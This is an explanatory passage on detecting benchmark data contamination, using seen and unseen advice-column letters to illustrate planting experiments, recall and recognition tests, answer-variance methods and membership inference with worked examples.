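Suppose researchers compare two models with a columnist on 50 letters. For both models, 20 of the letters are seen and 30 are unseen, and both have a win rate of 61%.

| | 20 seen letters | 30 unseen letters | All 50 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 55% | 61% |
| Model B | 50% | 68% | 61% |

Model A's total is (20 × 70% + 30 × 55%) / 50 = 61%. Model B's result on unseen letters is 68.3% before rounding, which gives the same total.

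If the seen and unseen letters are otherwise alike, model A would have scored about 55% without contamination and model B about 68%. Contamination therefore raised model A's score by six points and lowered model B's by seven. Model B's results are what we would expect from a good adviser that recites the columnist's replies whenever it can. Model A may have picked up useful points from readers' comments. Marking both totals down because 20 letters had leaked would make model B's score even less accurate.

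Even the separate win rates are uncertain with so few letters. If each letter counts as one win or loss, the 95% margin of error on model A's 15-point gap is about ±27 points, and model B's gap is no clearer. More raters per letter would reduce the noise from their disagreements, but the 20 seen letters might still happen to suit the model better than the 30 unseen ones. The seen letters are also likely to be older, and a columnist's subjects and style can change over time.

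### Planting test items on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of contamination directly by adding some test items to a model's training data and comparing its results on those with its results on similar items they left out. They have done this mostly with tests that have an answer key.

*Data Contamination* (Magar and Schwartz, 2022) reports an early experiment that distinguished between storing an answer and using it. The researchers trained BERT, an older kind of model that fills in missing words, on Wikipedia text in which they had planted sentences from film reviews, each labelled by how positive it was. They tested storage by having the model fill in missing labels, and use by fine-tuning it to classify sentences. With 200 copies of each planted sentence, the model was 60 percentage points more accurate on planted sentences than on new ones in the storage test, and almost 40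 points more accurate in the classification test. With 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, the difference was 15 points for storage and less than one for classification, so the model had stored some of the labels but hardly used them.

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained larger models from scratch and planted multiple-choice questions in the training data up to 144 times. Each model below received about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a ratio that an influential earlier study found efficient. The figures show the share of questions each model answered correctly.

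| Parameters | Not planted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

Four copies added six points for the smallest model and about 16 for each of the others. Training on more clean text reduced the effect. With twice the standard amount of training text, 12 copies raised the smallest model's score by 18 points, but with 15 times the standard amount they made no detectable difference. Many commercial models train on at least ten times the standard amount, so a few copies of a letter may raise their scores by less than the table shows.

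Larger models can learn from fewer copies. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with one billion and eight billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and planted texts in the training data up to 256 times. In the runs with 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the tests. The same number of copies had less effect in the runs with 500 billion tokens. Whether one copy of a letter influences a model therefore depends on the model's size and the amount of other text in its training data.

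The effect of planted text also depends on when the model sees it during training. When Wei and colleagues planted texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. Bordt and colleagues planted four copies of each question partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an earlier Olmo model with seven billion parameters. Its accuracy rose by an average of 17 points, but 87% of this gain disappeared after the model had completed another 13% of its remaining training. The experiments disagree about which timing has the largest effect. Wei and colleagues found more memorisation when all the copies came in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. Bordt and colleagues found the largest gains when the copies were spread throughout, as did Kocyigit and colleagues. Spreading the copies is also more realistic, because developers usually shuffle their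 data.

Later training may bring back some of what a model seems to have forgotten. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, planted five copies of maths and programming test questions near the start of a 25-billion-token training run. By the end of the run, the contaminated and clean models scored about the same. The researchers then trained both further on separate, clean practice questions, either by fine-tuning on worked answers or by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct answers. In nearly every case, the contaminated model then scored two to four points higher. The maths test has about 1,300 questions, so by the paper's own method the margin of error on each gap is roughly three to four points. No single gap is convincing, but nearly all of them favour the contaminated model. Chat models always get this kind of further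 training, so a test on a model fresh from pretraining could miss contamination that affects the finished product.

Items that enter during fine-tuning can have a larger effect. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on test questions and a stronger model's answers to them. It scored an average of 8.8 points higher on six tests than after clean fine-tuning. When the test questions appeared only in a short stage of reinforcement learning, scores were not significantly higher. The fine-tuning result would be more relevant if a developer used an advice column for fine-tuning.

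### Long answers

Most of these experiments asked for a label or a choice between options, but a columnist's reply may run to several hundred words. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues studied longer answers in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026) by adding up to 3,162 copies of a set of competition maths problems and their worked solutions to training data. With ten copies or fewer, their small models scored about the same as models trained without the problems. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to almost 100%.

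Long passages are hard for a model to recite because it has to get every token right. If it has a 99% chance of producing each correct token, it will complete a 100-token passage about 37% of the time and a 600-token passage (roughly 450 words) about once in 400 attempts.

In practice, a model often becomes more certain as it gets further into a familiar passage. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this with a formula for the loss on each token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct one:

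loss at token t ≈ E + A × t^(−α)

E is the part of the loss that never shrinks, A sets the size of the rest, and α sets how quickly the rest shrinks as the passage continues. The chance of reciting the whole passage depends on the loss summed over the passage. If E is above zero, the sum keeps growing and the chance falls exponentially with length, as in the 99% example. With enough copies, E falls almost to zero and α rises above 1, so the sum levels off. For example, if E is 0, A is 1 and α is 2, their approximation gives a chance of about 37% for any long passage.

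Random sampling makes it harder for a model to recite memorised text. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable. For the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and eliminated nearly all accuracy on solutions of 400 tokens.

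Length makes a text hard to recite but does much less to stop a model recalling its main points. A slip usually ruins a maths solution, but a reply to a letter can depart from the columnist's wording after two sentences and still reach the same conclusion. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems, their models' scores fell almost to zero, but these models had at most 344 million parameters and could hardly do the maths without the stored solutions. Spiesberger and colleagues trained more capable models on reworded puzzles and mysteries and found that soft contamination can raise scores. Wei and colleagues' results were mixed. A model trained on paraphrased exam questions could not answer the originals. But when made-up biographies were repeated many times, a model trained on varied paraphrases was better at supplying facts from a name alone than one trained on exact copies. The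 retellings of the trust-fund letter might likewise make its main points easier to recall than many copies of the original page would.

The answer-key results apply best to one-word crowd verdicts, which resemble multiple-choice answers, but a forum thread may contain hundreds of conflicting verdicts, while planted test questions come with one consistent answer. When a score measures similarity to an expert, the translation results are a reasonable guide to the direction of the effect but a poor guide to its size. Gan and colleagues cite evidence that memorisation matters most for factual questions and less for translation and reasoning, where models tend to produce new text. Advice is probably more like translation and reasoning. None of the planting experiments had people choose between two replies, so they don't show how often a model would recite a columnist's reply or how raters would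 respond.

### Posts in which the crowd blamed the writer

If models recite crowd verdicts, they should do so on old posts from r/AmITheAsshole, many of which they have probably trained on. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from earlier datasets, all with a top comment that blamed the writer. They told 11 models to answer only "YTA" (you're the asshole) or "NTA" (not the asshole) and limited the output to two tokens. The models, tested between March and August 2025, were GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven with downloadable weights.

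On average, the models cleared the writer in 51% of the posts, so they agreed with the top comment 49% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. A model that recalled every verdict would have agreed every time. In the agreement formula, r can't be higher than 49%, and it reaches 49% only if the models cleared the writer in every post whose verdict they didn't recall. If they would have blamed the writer in 40% of cases on their own judgment, recalling 15% of the verdicts would be enough to explain the result. These figures are averages, and an individual model may have recalled more.

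A model that always answered "NTA" would match many verdicts on an ordinary sample of the forum, but it would get every one of these posts wrong. A high score on these posts would therefore have been better evidence of memorised verdicts, because leniency could not explain it, but most of the models were too lenient to score highly.

GPT-4o's answer to one of the study's cases was very different from the top comment. The Decoder reports that someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether this was all right. The top comment explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. It may have trained on the thread, but its answer doesn't include the top comment's argument. The thread could still have influenced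 the answer, since other commenters might have defended the writer.

Outsiders can't confirm that the closed models were trained on these posts. If they were, the result shows that even widespread exposure need not make a model repeat the crowd's verdict. It doesn't rule out that the weights stored some information about the verdicts. Magar and Schwartz's model stored labels that it barely used, and a chat model might similarly have stored "YTA" for a post but answered "NTA" because its later training rewarded agreeable replies.

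## Tests that use only the model's answers

Anyone who can question a model can look for signs that it has memorised a letter, even when the developer keeps the training data private. The tester might ask the model to recite the letter, pick it out from reworded versions or answer it many times. All of these tests can miss contamination that left little trace in the model.

### Asking for the rest of the letter

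In the simplest recall test, the tester gives the model the opening of the trust-fund letter and asks it to continue exactly as the newspaper printed it. To test for the reference answer, the tester can supply the whole letter and ask for Appiah's reply. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the strict scoring rule that memorisation research usually applies. The tester takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and counts a success only if it produces the other 50 word for word. Looser versions measure the longest stretch of text that the model's output shares with the original.

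A match of several sentences is hard to explain except by memorisation, but short matches prove little. Almost any reply to this letter will contain "trust fund" and "$25,000 a month", because the letter does. The tester can measure how much overlap occurs without memorisation by running the same prompt on letters that the column published after the model's training ended.

A model that doesn't recite the letter may still have stored it. Developers train chat models not to reproduce copyrighted text, and some also filter their output. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) warns that this training may cause plain requests for a continuation to fail. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023, its evidence included 100 articles that GPT-4 had allegedly reproduced almost word for word. In *Information-Guided Identification of Training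 Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025) prompted OpenAI's models with the article openings from the lawsuit and found that by May 2024 the models no longer produced near copies. They suspect that OpenAI had trained the models further or added a filter.

Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models on well-known books in August and September 2025. Two continued a book when asked. The other two refused until the researchers bypassed their safeguards, and one of these then reproduced entire books almost word for word. In most experiments, however, the researchers recovered no more than 10% of a book. Further training can also make a chat model produce text that it normally does not. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), fine-tuned models reproduced at least two and a half times as much of the test books as the ordinary chat version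 of GPT-4o.

Other websites quote famous novels far more often than they quote advice columns, so we can't use these studies to estimate how often models have stored columns. But the studies show that a model's refusal is weak evidence that it has not seen the text.

### Naming the column

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, give the model a stronger cue. They write two prompts for the same unfinished item. In the guided prompt, they name the dataset and the part of it that contains the item, and ask for the exact continuation. In the general prompt, they ask for a continuation without naming the source. For the trust-fund letter, the guided prompt would include the name "The Ethicist", the newspaper and the date.

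They score the continuations in two ways. The first uses ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts contain in the same order, even if other words come between them. They count that part of the dataset as contaminated if the guided prompt produces significantly more overlap over a sample of ten items. The second uses GPT-4 as a judge and requires one exact copy or two near copies among the ten continuations.

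Naming the dataset raised GPT-4's average overlap from 0.16 to 0.37 on the test items of AG News, a set of news stories, but left it at 0.16 on the test items of a set of film reviews. The GPT-4 judge agreed with two human experts about all 14 dataset parts when the model under test was GPT-4, and about 13 of 14 when it was GPT-3.5. But the experts were also judging continuations, so their agreement shows that GPT-4 could recognise a near copy in 2023. It does not show how many leaked datasets the method missed.

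In *Data Contamination Quiz*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from a dataset, then used guided prompts to test whether the models would recite 100 of them. The models reproduced at most one. If the rate for advice letters were also 1%, a tester who tried ten letters would find no recitation about 90% of the time, even if all ten had been in the training data.

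Naming the column can also cause false alarms, because a model that has trained on many of Appiah's columns may imitate his style. Suppose naming "The Ethicist" raises the overlap from 0.17 to 0.29 on older replies, and from 0.16 to 0.25 on replies the model cannot have seen. The 0.09 gain on the unseen replies must come from style, which leaves only 0.03 of the 0.12 gain on the older replies that memorisation could explain. A tester who used only the older replies would attribute the whole gain to memorisation.

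### Filling in a missing word

A model that refuses to recite a page may still fill in a word missing from it. In a test called name cloze, the tester hides a character's name in a passage from a novel and asks the model to supply it. Advice letters rarely name anyone, so the tester has to hide some other detail.

Ravichander and colleagues use a small language model to find words that are hard to predict from the surrounding text. They hide these words one at a time and have a larger model fill them in. In their tests on novels, they treat a passage as memorised if the larger model restores at least two words. In the trust-fund letter, the tester might hide the monthly payment or the writer's age. "Consultant" would be a poor choice, because it is a stock answer for someone vague about his job. As a control, the tester can try the same gap on an older model whose training ended before the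 letter appeared. The word is guessable if that model can fill it in too.

The researchers tried their method on the 100 articles from the lawsuit, with 100 CNN articles from 2023 as unseen controls. In its best-balanced version, the test flagged 44 of the *Times* articles for GPT-4, and its precision of 64.7% implies that it also flagged 24 of the CNN articles. When the researchers excluded words that other small models could guess, it flagged 14 *Times* articles and 6 from CNN. Asking for a continuation did worse than chance, flagging 50 *Times* articles and 57 from CNN. Even the better results are hard to interpret because the two groups came from different news organisations, and one may have been easier for GPT-4 to predict. For an advice column, later letters from the same column would be more closely matched controls.

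### Picking out the original

In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to recognise a text. Because it answers with a single letter, safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text are less likely to interfere.

In Golchin and Surdeanu's quiz, each question contains an original item, three versions in which GPT-4 has replaced some words with synonyms, and the option "none of the provided options". A tester could write the same kind of question using a sentence from Appiah's reply. The model should not favor his exact words unless they were in its training data.

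Models also tend to favour certain positions in a list, so the researchers first run the quiz without any originals. On AG News, GPT-4 chose the first option 29 times out of 100, "none" 71 times, and the second, third and fourth options never. The researchers then put the originals in the positions it had never chosen. When the originals were in second place, GPT-4 chose them 88 times. The researchers also deliberately contaminated some models by fine-tuning them on test items. The quiz identified 70% to 88% of these planted items, and it flagged at most 5% of items when none had been planted. Fine-tuning is stronger exposure than one web page in pretraining, so the quiz would probably find a smaller share of letters that leaked through pretraining.

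Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DE-COP*, use longer passages and freer paraphrases. They present each passage with three paraphrases in all 24 orders and record how often the model picks the original. They compare the average for a suspect book with the average for books published after training. On suspect books, ChatGPT and Claude 2.1 chose correctly about 73% of the time. A version of name cloze succeeded 35% of the time, and asking for a continuation succeeded 2% to 5% of the time. The gap comes partly from the format, since guessing scores 25% with four options and almost nothing when the model has to write out the passage.

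Ten people who took the test scored 34%, which Duarte and colleagues take as evidence that the originals do not stand out. But the originals do stand out to newer models. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) ran the test on technical books from the publisher O'Reilly Media, using paraphrases by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On books published after training, which the models should not have seen, GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the original 31% of the time, GPT-4o mini 57% and GPT-4o 78%. The stronger models were apparently better at telling human writing from a machine's paraphrase. A score of 78% on Appiah's columns would therefore not be clear evidence that GPT-4o had memorised them, even though guessing would give only 25%.

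Rosenblat and colleagues therefore measured how well the scores separated older books from newer ones. For the paywalled text, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.82, meaning that a randomly chosen older book would score higher than a randomly chosen newer one 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.60 to 0.96, because there were only five newer books. The researchers also found that two of their supposedly unseen books were contaminated.

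Advice columns also provide few passages to test. Duarte and colleagues averaged over about 34 passages per book, while a 450-word reply yields only three or four of similar length. The test is therefore better suited to detecting training on an archive of columns than on one letter. The tester also has to check the paraphrases, because a model can rule out flawed ones without having seen the book. *Copyright Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some paraphrases in the DE-COP data were a fifth as long as the original and others two and a half times as long, and that some options were error messages or unfinished sentences.

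Both tests check for exact wording, so they are likely to miss soft contamination, such as when a model has learned Appiah's advice from a retelling.

### Asking where a post came from

A tester can also ask the model whether it recognises the source of a text. In 2025, Russo and colleagues used this question to filter posts from r/AmITheAsshole and reduce the risk that models would judge them from memory. They had GPT-4o mini retell each post as a neutral dilemma without the forum's jargon, then asked it three times whether the retelling appeared to come from the forum. They dropped any post that it flagged even once, which left 1,618 dilemmas, or 7.2% of the posts.

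The model probably recognised the genre of the posts rather than the posts themselves. In this genre, someone describes a quarrel with relatives, friends or colleagues in great detail and wonders who was in the wrong. The posts are from the second half of 2024, which Russo and colleagues note was after the GPT cutoff. Rosenblat and colleagues give that cutoff as October 2023 for GPT-4o mini. If that date is right, the model had no stored copy of these posts, yet it flagged about 93% of them. The filter's question also named the forum, which may have made a yes more likely.

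All the posts came from r/AmITheAsshole, so "yes" was always correct. To learn what the question measures, a tester would have to ask it about other texts, such as letters to Dear Abby and invented quarrels. If the model attributed most of those to the forum too, its answers would be little evidence that it recognizes even the genre.

Asking three times makes the filter strict without making it accurate. If the model had a 58% chance of saying yes to any post, regardless of content, three independent questions would leave about 7% of posts (0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42) unflagged, and those posts would be a random selection. The model's answers were probably more systematic than that, but we can't tell from the survival rate alone.

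If the filter did detect the genre, it removed the posts most typical of the forum, and those left may differ in subject or in how clearly one person is to blame. Russo and colleagues do not compare the kept posts with the dropped ones. The kept posts were probably also selected or grouped in some other way, because they are spread almost evenly over five levels of agreement among commenters, with 323 or 324 at each level.

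On the dilemmas the filter kept, the share of favourable judgments from the three OpenAI models differed from the commenters' share by 23 to 25 percentage points on average. The difference on the dropped posts is unknown. Suppose a model has memorised nothing and agrees with the crowd on 80% of typical posts and 65% of unusual ones. If most posts are typical and the filter drops all of those, the model's agreement would fall from about 79% to 65%. A researcher might attribute the fall to the removal of contamination, even though it came from removing the easier posts.

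The filter can also miss memorised posts. A model may have learned that most people blamed the guest who brought a dog to a wedding, but not which website the story came from. Russo and colleagues ran the filter only on GPT-4o mini, so it provides little evidence about the other nine models they tested, some of which may have had different training data.

### Comparing repeated answers

Other tests measure how much a model's answers vary when the tester asks the same question many times. A model that recites a stored answer should produce nearly the same text each time. CDD, a method from 2024, compares the model's answer at temperature 0 with many answers sampled at a higher temperature. It measures the differences by edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn one text into another, and treats many near-identical answers as a sign of memorisation.

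CDD only works if the answers have room to vary. Golchin and Surdeanu point out that it flags nearly everything when they don't. A model that answers "NTA" 50 times out of 50 may have memorised the verdict, or the case may be easy.

For reworded test items, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DVD*, look for unusually large variation instead. They argue that a model trained on a paraphrase sometimes follows the solution it has memorised and sometimes departs from it, so its answers fall into two groups. They sample 50 answers to an item and find the 20 tokens in each answer to which the model gave the lowest probability. For each answer they calculate

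D = (sum of the log-probabilities of those 20 tokens) / (number of tokens in the answer)

The DVD score is the variance of D over the 50 answers. Calculating it requires token probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models. The test in *Data Contamination Calibration for Black-box LLMs* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also requires them, despite the "black-box" in the title. Both tests are therefore close to membership inference, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data.

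If m is the share of answers that follow the memorised solution, the variance of D is

m × (variance among those answers) + (1 − m) × (variance among the others) + m × (1 − m) × (difference between the two averages)²

Suppose half the answers follow the memorised solution, the variance within each group is 0.01, and the group averages are −0.2 and −0.6. The total variance is 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.05, five times the variance within either group. If every answer followed the memorised solution, m would be 1 and the last term would disappear. Memorisation could therefore make the answers to a letter unusually uniform if the model always recites the solution, or unusually varied if it does so half the time. The tester has to know the normal amount of variation to interpret either result.

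Liang and colleagues tested DVD by fine-tuning four Qwen models, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, on reworded versions of maths and general reasoning questions. The rewordings changed names, settings, numbers or the order of the story. DVD separated contaminated from clean questions with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.77, while CDD scored 0.49 to 0.60, at or near chance in most cases. DVD beat every other method in 15 of the 16 combinations of model, question set and training method. But even at 0.77, a clean question scores higher than a contaminated one in almost a quarter of random pairs, so a researcher could not rely on DVD to decide whether a single letter is contaminated.

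Advice is likely to be harder to test. Liang and colleagues warn that answers to open-ended questions normally vary more, and that testers should calibrate the scores for each kind of task. Half of a model's answers might advise the man with the trust fund to confess tonight, and the other half might advise him to see a counsellor first. The answers would form two groups because both courses are reasonable, even if the model had not been trained on the letter. Differences in length would also affect the score. A fair comparison would use letters from the same column that were not in the training data, with the same instructions and length limit.

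Uniform answers are also hard to interpret, because chat models may use the same moral language for every problem. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem, a theft of food and a broken promise. Other models then sorted more than 600 responses into the six stages of Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which runs from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the responses, compared with about 20% for people. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, ranging from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem.

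The paper calls the responses to different dilemmas "logically indistinguishable", but stages can't show that, because two answers can both appeal to universal principles and recommend opposite actions. The paper also reports a consistency coefficient above 0.90. The main text describes this as a separate figure for each model, but the appendix describes a calculation across all the models, which could produce a high figure simply because the same models scored highest on every dilemma.

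Even the narrower finding about moral language is a problem for a test like CDD. The study compared answers to different dilemmas, while CDD compares repeated answers to one, but a model with a fixed way of discussing moral problems could give similar answers in both cases. If 50 answers to the trust-fund letter all make the same points about honesty and mutual respect, the tester should check whether the model also makes those points about letters that cannot have been in its training data. The six dilemmas in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* don't provide this check, because they are so widely discussed that the models were almost certainly trained on them.

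## Membership inference

Membership inference uses the probability a language model gives each token of a text to estimate whether the text was in its training data. Training raises the probability of the text a model trains on, so a tester who can read these probabilities can check for the trust-fund letter without getting the model to reproduce it. The main difficulty is that a model also gives high probability to ordinary text. "I have been married for ten years" would score high even if no column had ever printed it.

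### Scores from token probabilities

The simplest score is the average loss, for which Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, give this formula:

average loss = −(1/n) × [log p(token 1) + … + log p(token n)]

Each p is the probability the model gave to that token, given the tokens before it. Probable text has a low loss, so the tester chooses a threshold and flags any letter whose loss is below it.

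Suppose four tokens in a letter have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.01. Their losses are 0.11, 0.69, 0.22 and 4.61, which average 1.41. If training on the letter had raised the last probability to 0.2, that token's loss would be 1.61 and the average 0.66. Surprising tokens, such as the sum of money or the writer's age, should give the most evidence of training, but a long letter has so many predictable tokens that the average hides the difference.

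Min-K%, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore averages the loss over only the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities:

Min-K% = −(1/m) × [sum of log p over the m least probable tokens]

In the example, with k at 25, the score is 4.61 without training on the letter and 1.61 with it.

A later version, Min-K%++, also takes into account how uncertain the model was at each point:

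token score = (log p(token) − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average log-probability of all the tokens that could have come next, weighted by their probabilities, and σ is the standard deviation of those log-probabilities, weighted the same way. A probability of 0.01 is normal where any of a hundred first names could follow, but very low where the model gave almost all the probability to a different word. The final score is the average over the k% of tokens that score lowest.

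Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, describe two other ways to allow for ordinary text. One divides the text's loss by its size after compression with zlib, a standard program. The other subtracts the average loss of slightly altered copies, on the theory that a model trained on the original should predict its exact wording better.

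A tester can score the letter and the columnist's reply separately, since a model may have trained on one without the other. When scoring the reply, the tester gives the model the letter as context.

### Comparing the model with other models

Another way to allow for ordinary text is to subtract the loss that a second model, called the reference model, gives to the same text:

score = loss under the tested model − loss under the reference model

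A conventional letter has a low loss under both models, so its score is near zero. A strongly negative score means the tested model gives the text unusually high probability.

The reference model should have trained on similar text but not on the letter itself. Duan and colleagues found that most of the reference models they tried worked poorly. They point out that developers who collect data from the same web end up with much of the same text. A model whose training ended before the letter appeared can't have trained on it, but it is older, probably weaker, and would be worse at predicting references to recent events.

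The likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, uses many reference models. The tester trains them on random halves of a collection of texts, so that about half of the models train on any given letter. The losses of the letter then form two distributions, one for models that trained on it and one for models that didn't. The tester compares how well each distribution explains the loss under the model being tested:

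likelihood ratio = p(observed loss | letter in the training data) / p(observed loss | letter not in the training data)

For example, the losses might follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.2, centred on 2.0 for models that trained on the letter and 2.3 for models that didn't. If the tested model's loss is 2.1, the ratio is about 1.5. If the model trained on 20 of the 50 letters in a study, the odds that it trained on any one letter start at 2 to 3, and this result raises them to roughly even.

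LiRA compares different models' scores on the same letter, so a letter no longer looks suspicious just because it is ordinary. But LiRA works best with dozens or hundreds of reference models, and few researchers can afford to train even one large one.

### What a weak test does to 50 letters

Two rates describe how well a test works at a given threshold. The true positive rate is the share of seen letters that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unseen letters that it flags. Moving the threshold raises or lowers both. The AUROC, often called the AUC, summarises all thresholds in one number. It is the chance that a randomly chosen seen item scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, as in the tests on O'Reilly's books.

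Suppose a study uses 50 letters, 20 of them seen, and a test that catches 15% of seen letters at a 5% false positive rate. On average, it produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen letters | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Unseen letters | 1.5 | 28.5 | 30 |

A third of the flags are false alarms, and the test misses 17 letters that were in the training data. If the researchers drop the flagged letters and report results on the "clean" remainder, 37% of the letters they keep will still be from the training data, compared with 40% at the start.

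Dropping the flagged letters changes the result just as little. A model that wins 70% of comparisons on the seen letters and 55% on the unseen ones has an overall win rate of 61%. If the flagged letters are typical of their groups, dropping them lowers that rate to 60.6%, still well above the 55% for unseen letters. A reader who knew the researchers had screened the letters with membership inference might mistake 60.6% for an uncontaminated score.

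If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, this test has an AUROC of about 0.67, which is better than most methods have achieved under fair conditions.

### The date confound

The first results looked much better. Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% on WikiMIA, a set of passages from Wikipedia pages about events. The seen passages came from before 2017, and the unseen ones from 2023 or later, too late for the models to have trained on them. Min-K% reached an AUROC of 0.74 on one of Meta's Llama models, and 0.88 for GPT-3 on a similar collection of books. Researchers then tested at least ten other methods on the same data or on data split by date in much the same way.

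Duan and colleagues tested five methods on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on a public corpus, the Pile. For unseen text, they used a held-out portion of the Pile from the same sources and period. No method had an AUROC above 0.6 on any type of text except computer code. On Wikipedia, comparison with a reference model did best, at 0.58 for the largest Pythia model. When they kept the same model and source of seen passages but replaced the unseen passages with articles created from August 2023 onwards, the same method scored 0.80.

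Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, kept WikiMIA's recent passages and replaced the older ones with Wikipedia text from the Pile's held-out portion, so the Pythia models had trained on neither group. Min-K% still separated the groups by age, with an AUROC of 0.7, and labelled the older text as seen.

Two other teams then separated seen from unseen passages without using a language model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, extracted the dates mentioned in each WikiMIA passage and guessed that the passage was seen if all the dates fell before 2023. At a 5% false positive rate, this identified 52% of the seen passages, compared with 43% for the best published attack. A simple classifier based on which words occurred in a passage identified 95%. Their blind methods beat the best reported attack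 on all eight collections in the paper.

Meeus and colleagues built a classifier that only counted words, and it reached an AUROC of 0.99 on WikiMIA. It also did well on a collection of books published between 1850 and 1910, which researchers had tried to balance by matching publication dates. Project Gutenberg had put the seen and unseen books online at different times, and its standard notices had changed in between. After Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of each book, the classifier still scored 0.89.

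The collection most like an advice column comes from Ye and colleagues, who used Stack Exchange questions and treated those posted before 2017 as seen and those from 2023 as unseen. The word counter scored 0.61, which indicates less bias than in WikiMIA but is still higher than nearly all the scores Duan and colleagues obtained from real attacks on fairly divided text.

### Why a weekly column invites the same error

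Researchers testing for contamination with an advice column might treat letters from before a model's training cutoff as seen and later letters as unseen. If the column prints one letter a week, 50 letters on each side of the cutoff cover almost two years, and the average seen letter is about a year older than the average unseen one. The subjects can change a good deal in that time, so letters from 2021 may be about vaccinations and cancelled weddings, and letters from 2023 about a student who used ChatGPT. A model trained before ChatGPT existed would give the later letter a higher loss even if it had never trained on any of the column.

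Choosing letters from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Das and colleagues examined a collection of scientific papers from February and March 2023, one month on each side of a cutoff. The March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a formatting command from the template of a computer vision conference whose submission deadline fell that month. A weekly column also supplies only about four letters a month, far too few for a useful test.

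A better check is to run a word-counting classifier on the same letters first. If it separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.65, a membership test that scores 0.66 provides almost no evidence of contamination. Meeus and colleagues warn that a poor result from the classifier doesn't prove that the groups match, because a better classifier might find a difference. With only 100 letters to learn from, the classifier could easily miss a difference. The tester can also score the letters with an older model that trained on neither group. If the same gap appears, contamination can't be the cause.

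Researchers can also bias a membership test by filtering the unseen group too strictly. Duan and colleagues kept only unseen passages that shared at most 20% of their seven-word runs with the training data. This raised the AUROC of average loss on Wikipedia from 0.52 to 0.67, because the remaining passages were unusual. If researchers searched an open corpus and used only the letters that overlapped with it least as their unseen group, the test would look more accurate than it was.

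### The likelihood-ratio attack at scale

The low-compute methods that failed in 2024 may have been too crude, or training may leave too faint a trace of most texts. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by running LiRA on a scale that others had considered impractical. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and one billion parameters, on text from the web corpus C4. Their main experiments used 128 reference models for each attack, and doubling that number improved the AUROC by only 0.2%.

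The attack clearly beat guessing, but its AUROC stayed between 0.55 and 0.70 for models trained once on their data, with the standard 20 tokens of training text per parameter. Repetition made texts easier to detect. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when the researchers trained it twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. A letter that dozens of sites reprinted should therefore be easier to detect than one that appeared once. Longer texts and texts used late in training also tended to be easier to detect.

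Hayes and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what attacks that use less compute could achieve in the same setting. The limit may differ for commercial models. Larger models were easier to attack when the amount of training data stayed the same, but commercial models also train on far more text, which tends to make any single text harder to detect.

The results for individual texts were unstable. The chance that the attack identified a given text in the training data varied with the order of that data and with the model under attack. The standard deviation of this chance averaged 14 percentage points, and for many texts the chance was close to 50%. A second training run on the same letters could therefore change whether the attack identified one of them.

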